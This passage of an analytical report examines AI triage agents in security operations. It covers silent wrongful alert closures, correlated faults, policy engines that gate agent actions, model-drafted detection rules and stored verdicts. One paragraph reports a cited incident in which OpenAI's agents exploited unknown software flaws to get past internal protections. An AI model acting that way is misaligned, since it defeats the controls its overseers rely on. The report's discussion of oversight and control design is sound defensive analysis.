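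An agent that runs on a hosted model could inherit a fault like this. Suppose 0.8% of the decisions in the example go to a faulty server, where the error rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. This adds 144 wrongful actions a day to the usual 2,000, spread among 10,000 customers. If customers report 5% of errors, the vendor gets about 7 extra reports a day on top of 100. Since the daily count normally varies by about 10, the vendor might need more than two weeks to be confident that reports had increased.

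Grouping the reports by server would reveal the fault much faster, because the faulty server would produce about 8 reports a day, compared with 0.8 from a healthy server handling the same number of decisions. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, after users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. The Codex team's main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. The engineers then made it possible to trace each complaint to the hardware that had handled the request, and ran the same evaluations on every type of hardware. They removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. They found several small causes, including a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large one.

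Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time with changes to its coding product instead of its servers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different groups of users at different times, so that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a session. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed it, and it took more than a week to find. Another was an instruction to write shorter answers. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

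These cases are good evidence that the same fault can affect users in many places while each user seems to be having ordinary bad luck. However, they involved worse text and code, not wrongful security actions, and a company whose server suddenly went offline would probably complain sooner than these users did.

### The alerts nobody reopens

Customers can report a wrongful action because they notice that a machine has stopped working, but a wrongful closure has no such effect. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of faults in systems that run language models, calls failures "loud" if they set off ordinary monitoring and "silent" if they look like successful responses. Loud failures get fixed because someone sees them, while silent ones persist and rarely appear in incident reports. By this definition, wrongful closures are mostly silent.

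Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find the ones an agent closed wrongly. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a real SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from successful attacks. Suppose such a SOC gets 50,000 alerts a day, five of them from successful attacks, and its agent wrongly closes one of those five each day. An analyst who rechecked 100 random closed alerts a day would find a wrongful closure about once every 500 days. At 13 minutes per alert, the checks would take almost 22 hours of work a day.

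Agents don't necessarily check more carefully before they close an alert. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, the five common approaches made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before closing.

The agent's written explanation can also make a wrongly closed alert harder to spot. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) examined 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. In one case, an error page got into the model's source material, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened. An agent whose log search fails could similarly write a convincing reason to close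 the alert.

Wu's study covers one small system and includes only failures that were silent at first, so it can't show how common such failures are. It probably also understates how long they last, because it omits failures that nobody has found yet. One of Wu's remedies was to break the system deliberately and check that the alarms went off. A security team could similarly stage harmless attacks and count how many the agent closes, although the result would apply only to attacks like the staged ones.

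A company may learn of a missed attack only when the intruder causes damage or someone else finds the evidence. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025. In 34% of cases the victim first heard about the intrusion from an outside party, and in 14% from the attacker. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so after 122 days they may be unable to tell whether an agent closed an early alert about the intruder.

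Wrongful closures could easily do more harm than wrongful actions. If 0.01% of the 2 million daily alerts in the example came from successful attacks, the agent would handle 200 of them a day. It would wrongly close about 6 at the 3.1% miss rate that Tsegai and colleagues measured for their own workflow, and about 81 at the 40.4% rate of the best common approach. If each mistake led to 1,000 machine-hours of repairs, another invented figure, the daily total would be about 6,200 machine-hours at the lower rate and 81,000 at the higher one, compared with 8,000 for wrongful actions.

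These totals are probably too high, because one attack often raises several alerts and the agent may catch a later one. Rules and human analysts would also have missed some of the attacks. But a thirteenfold difference between two agents would be very hard to see from the number of machines they wrongly isolated, which is the figure customers are most likely to report.

### When the agents make the outage worse

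Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to cause outages of their own, contrary to what the comparison of scattered errors with outages assumes. His *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) responds to software developer Boris Tane's proposal that agents handle faults in a company's systems first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem.

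Hochstein agrees that agents will often succeed. But to do so they need permission to change systems without approval, and one day they will face a fault too complex for them. Tane expects them to ask for help at that point. Hochstein worries that they will instead attempt a repair that makes things worse. The people who eventually join will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

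Hochstein bases the argument partly on earlier accidents, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which automatic controls behaved unexpectedly. Hochstein also cites a security incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal protections, something a reasonable colleague would not have done. Experience with people is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do when it is stuck, and Hochstein doubts that more capable models will be easier to predict.

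This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of an agent turning an operational fault into a larger outage. But the mechanism is plausible for security agents. If a faulty content update made thousands of machines behave strangely, agents at many companies might mistake this for an attack and isolate the machines, which might then be unable to download the corrected update. Each agent would have made one local mistake, but the companies would all need repair staff at the same time.

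If agents caused one outage of 2 million machine-hours every ten years, it would average about 550 machine-hours a day, far less than the 8,000 from everyday errors in the example. With an error rate of 0.01%, however, everyday errors would account for only 800 a day, and the rare outage would make up about 40% of the total.

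## Which agent decisions can be turned into rules that can be tested?

A company can turn an agent's decision into a testable rule if a program can check everything the decision depends on. For example, a program can check whether a server is a domain controller by looking it up in a list, but it usually can't check whether a contractor's login from a hotel is suspicious.

Rules can limit or replace part of an agent's judgement. A written policy can block some of the actions an agent proposes. A model can draft a rule that people then test and release. A company can also store the verdict on a harmless alert and reuse it when the same alert recurs.

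### A policy between the agent and the server

A policy is a deterministic rule that limits what an agent may do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids outside contractors from reading health data at night. Software compares each proposed action with the policy and refuses any that break it.

For instance, a company might let its agent isolate a machine without approval only if all of these conditions hold:

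- The machine is not on the list of critical servers.
- No approved maintenance covers the machine at that time.
- The agent has searched the machine's recent logins during this investigation.
- An administrator can reconnect the machine remotely.

Each of the four conditions is true or false, so there are 16 combinations, and the software should allow the isolation in only one. A tester can try all 16 in seconds without running the model, and the results still hold if the vendor switches models. The property tests described earlier check recorded runs for similar conditions, but a policy blocks a disallowed action before it happens.

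These tests establish that the agent can't isolate a server when the rules forbid it, as long as the agent has no way to reach the server without going through the check. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) therefore recommends using operating-system and network controls to force every tool call through the check. It also recommends that the software refuse actions whenever the policy engine fails, which a tester can check by making the engine fail.

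The tests can't show that an isolation the rules permit is correct, because the agent may have misread the logins. Adding conditions to the rules helps only if those conditions separate attacks from ordinary work. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that a pattern that matches a malicious command also matches the same command when an engineer runs it for a good reason.

The maintenance condition is also a problem because a program can't tell from a ticket for "the storage servers" whether a particular machine is under maintenance. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), policy languages work on structured fields, and no equivalent yet exists for natural language. If a language model interprets the text instead, as in some products, the 16 tests would still pass, but the answer about maintenance could change from run to run. Making staff choose machine names from a list would be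 more reliable.

Permitted actions can also cause harm when combined. An agent could take a whole department offline by isolating 40 laptops, even if the policy allows each isolation. The company therefore also needs a cap on the number of actions and an emergency stop.

*CyberLLM* (2026), a system for protecting vehicles, gives the model even less freedom. A fixed playbook chooses the main response steps, and the model can only propose additions. A separate model can veto a step that passed the fixed checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. Its errors can therefore delay a response but can't cause a forbidden one.

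*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lets an agent take only reversible actions on its own, such as ending a login session. It first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which the other machines need to find each other by name. This tests decisions that did not exist before release. The simulation can predict what isolating a machine would break, but it can't determine whether the machine was compromised.

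### Human review and automatic containment

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the November 2026 triage study, measured the benefits and drawbacks of automatic action. It simulated an organisation with 200 people and 343 managed devices, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulated activity included 26 types of attack, along with harmless events that resembled them. Software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model judged each alert malicious, harmless or in need of review.

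One experiment fed the model's verdicts into a simulated response. Under automatic containment, the system isolated the target at once if the verdict was "malicious" with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "harmless", and sent the rest to people for review. A stricter version raised the confidence threshold for isolation to 0.95.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment | Stricter threshold |
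|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | Not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not reported |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 | Not reported |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful automatic actions a day | None | 2 | 1.3 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast, but its median of 8.9 minutes covers only the 17 attacks it contained. It missed 15 that human review would have contained, largely because the model closed alerts about real attacks. The comparison may overstate how well human review works, since the study treats it only as a delay and gives no error rate for it.

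The higher threshold made little difference. The study scored a day and a half of activity, so the daily rates correspond to about 24 actions (3 wrongful) at the lower threshold and 21 (2 wrongful) at the higher one. The higher threshold prevented one wrongful action and two correct ones, which is too few to tell whether it helps.

The share of wrongful actions would probably be higher in a real company. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day, far more than an organisation of 200 people would face. If attacks were a tenth as common and harmless look-alikes stayed as frequent, correct actions would fall from 14 a day to about 1.4, and the 2 wrongful actions a day would be more than half of the total.

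### A policy for closing alerts

The study also tested a policy for closures. On the same simulated activity, a small model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, cut the false alarms that reached analysts from 32.7 to 2.7 a day. But it closed 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. As a result, 17 of the 39 attacks the software had detected no longer had any open alert.

The policy let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts and recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks, leaving 11 still lost. It also added 4.6 false alarms a day, or about seven over the day and a half. This is a very good trade-off, though it would be less favourable with fewer attacks.

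A more complete system applied the policy before running the model. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, as did some rare and severe signals, and Gemini 4 evaluated the rest. Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. This routing can be tested like a rule because fixed calculations produce the risk score and the model cannot close those alerts.

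The other 25 attacks depended on Gemini 4, which lost none of them while reducing false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. With only 25 attacks, however, the true loss rate could still be as high as 11%, by the same calculation as for clean trials. In three new simulated periods, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

The policy also can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. In the first three periods, the system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

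### A fixed threshold on a number that varies

A rule such as "close the alert only if the agent's confidence is at least 0.9" is deterministic, but the confidence is part of the model's output and can vary between runs. Suppose an agent judges the file-server alert harmless on every run, with a stated confidence that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95. The rule would close the alert on half of the runs. A tester can confirm that the software leaves an alert open at 0.89, but that test doesn't show whether the agent will state 0.89 or 0.91 on a given run.

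*WARDEN* (Zane, 2026) describes a triage agent that scores each alert from 0 to 100. Alerts below 30 count as harmless, those above 70 count as attacks, and people review the rest. A second model reviewed 35 of the agent's investigations and changed the score by 10 to 15 points in four of them. None of the four verdicts changed, but one score fell from 40 to 30, and a drop of one more point would have made that alert count as harmless.

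A confidence that never varies can be just as unhelpful. The November study trained several small models on examples that always gave a confidence of 0.9, and the models then stated 0.9 on every answer, so every "harmless" verdict passed the confidence test. One of these models missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. The risk score was the only part of the policy that still kept any attacks from being missed.

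Stated confidence was not very informative in the larger models either. The study measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 flash-lite scored 0.25, the score a model would get by answering 50% every time. Gemini 4 did somewhat better, at 0.18.

### Rules that a model drafts

When a model drafts a rule, its randomness matters much less, because people test and release a finished file. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that drafts rules for recognising web requests that exploit newly disclosed software flaws. For each flaw, the model writes five candidate rules at different temperatures, so that the drafts vary, and revises each one up to five times. The candidates then go through these checks:

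1. A model writes seven malicious and three harmless requests, and the rule has to classify at least eight correctly. The allowance is there because the model may have mislabelled some of them.
2. A model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks, and how likely it is to match something that merely tends to accompany them.
3. The system runs the rule on a sample of real traffic, up to five billion records a month. The rule has to match requests from between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
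4. More than 70% of those addresses have to be known sources of malicious traffic.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

The two checks on real traffic apply only to rules that don't examine the body of a request. They are the most useful checks here for catching wrong matches, because real traffic contains harmless requests that nobody would think to invent. A rule could still match a rare harmless request that isn't in the sample.

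In a comparison on 50 flaws, adding the second check also reduced false positives by 67% without reducing the number of good rules. But it can't replace running the rule. Given one good and one bad rule, the model scored the good one higher about 75% of the time. When the researchers compared its reasoning with experts' on nine rules, it was overconfident about three. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) also uses a second model to review drafted rules, and notes that this review is not designed to deal with hallucinations.

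AWS deliberately limits how many flaws the system processes so that engineers can keep up with reviewing them. A company that lifted such a limit to respond faster would lose much of the advantage of having a rule that people can test.

A model can draft a response playbook in the same way. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that builds a workflow for each case and starts in a "dry-run" mode, which records the steps without carrying them out. A company still has to check each new workflow, whereas it can test a saved playbook once and reuse it.

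### Stored verdicts

Tsegai and colleagues note that detection rules often fire repeatedly on the same common patterns. If analysts have already established that a nightly backup causes a certain alert, a program can recognise later alerts of that kind and close them without calling a model.

Zane's system closes some alerts by matching them with stored patterns. It closed nine of 60 real alerts this way, each in about a tenth of a second, while a full investigation took at least two minutes. Analysts approved all nine closures, but nine are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 28%. When an alert matches a pattern only weakly, a model decides whether the pattern applies, so those closures can still vary.

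A stored verdict can be repeatable but wrong if circumstances change. Zane gives the example of a process that is harmless on a workday but part of an attack at the weekend. The stored patterns cover only the alert's own fields, so they miss this context. *Memoir* (2026), a system for alerts about flaws in program code, stores why an earlier alert was harmless, along with rules for checking that the reason still applies. In its tests, this check was necessary to avoid dismissing real flaws.

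Stored verdicts also tend to stay in force after people stop reviewing them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers add exclusions to stop a rule from raising an alert in circumstances they consider harmless. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years.

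Many of these exclusions may still be correct, but maintainers did not seem to review the riskier ones any sooner than the rest. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the collection's only protection against an attack technique, 63 were still in force. One likely reason is that an exclusion suppresses the alerts that would prompt someone to reconsider it. Giving each stored verdict an expiry date would force a review, though a few investigations would have to be repeated.

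### When a shared rule is worth the risk

A shared rule produces the same decision every time, so one mistake in it can affect every customer. In the earlier example, about 500 of 1,000 agents mistook a new administration tool for an attack. Suppose the vendor instead examines the tool once and ships a rule for it, and such rules are wrong 10% of the time (an invented figure). The average number of wrongly isolated servers falls from 500 to 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are wrongly isolated and a 90% chance that none are.

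The vendor can reduce that worst case by releasing the rule to ten companies first, and can correct a mistake everywhere by changing one file. Neither is possible when each agent makes the judgement afresh. Since August 2024, SigmaHQ's format has allowed one central filter to apply an exclusion to many detection rules at once. This makes exclusions easier to maintain, but a bad one does more harm.

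Whether the trade is worth it depends mainly on what happens when the rule is wrong:

| Decision | Suitable form | Result if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a domain controller or the only DNS server | Shared policy that requires approval | People at many companies have to approve actions that the agent could have taken sooner |
| Blocking requests that exploit a known flaw | Drafted rule, tested on real traffic and released in stages | Many sites turn away legitimate visitors until the vendor withdraws the rule |
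| Closing alerts about one company's nightly backup | Stored verdict for that company, with an expiry date | One company may miss an attack |
| Isolating a file server after an unusual login during maintenance | Agent's recommendation, which a person approves | No rule to share |

Policies that require approval are the safest rules to share, because a mistake usually only causes a delay. In the November study, human review took about 20 minutes longer than automatic containment at the median. That delay could be serious in a fast attack, but a wrong rule for closing alerts could hide the same attack at every company that uses it, and nobody would have a reason to look. Stored verdicts are therefore better kept local, even though each company then has to investigate for itself.

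Rules will mostly take over the easy cases, so the agent's error rate may appear to get worse. If an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 alerts and rules take over 800 that it always got right, it will make the same 10 errors in the remaining 200. Its error rate rises from 1% to 5%, although the company is no worse off.
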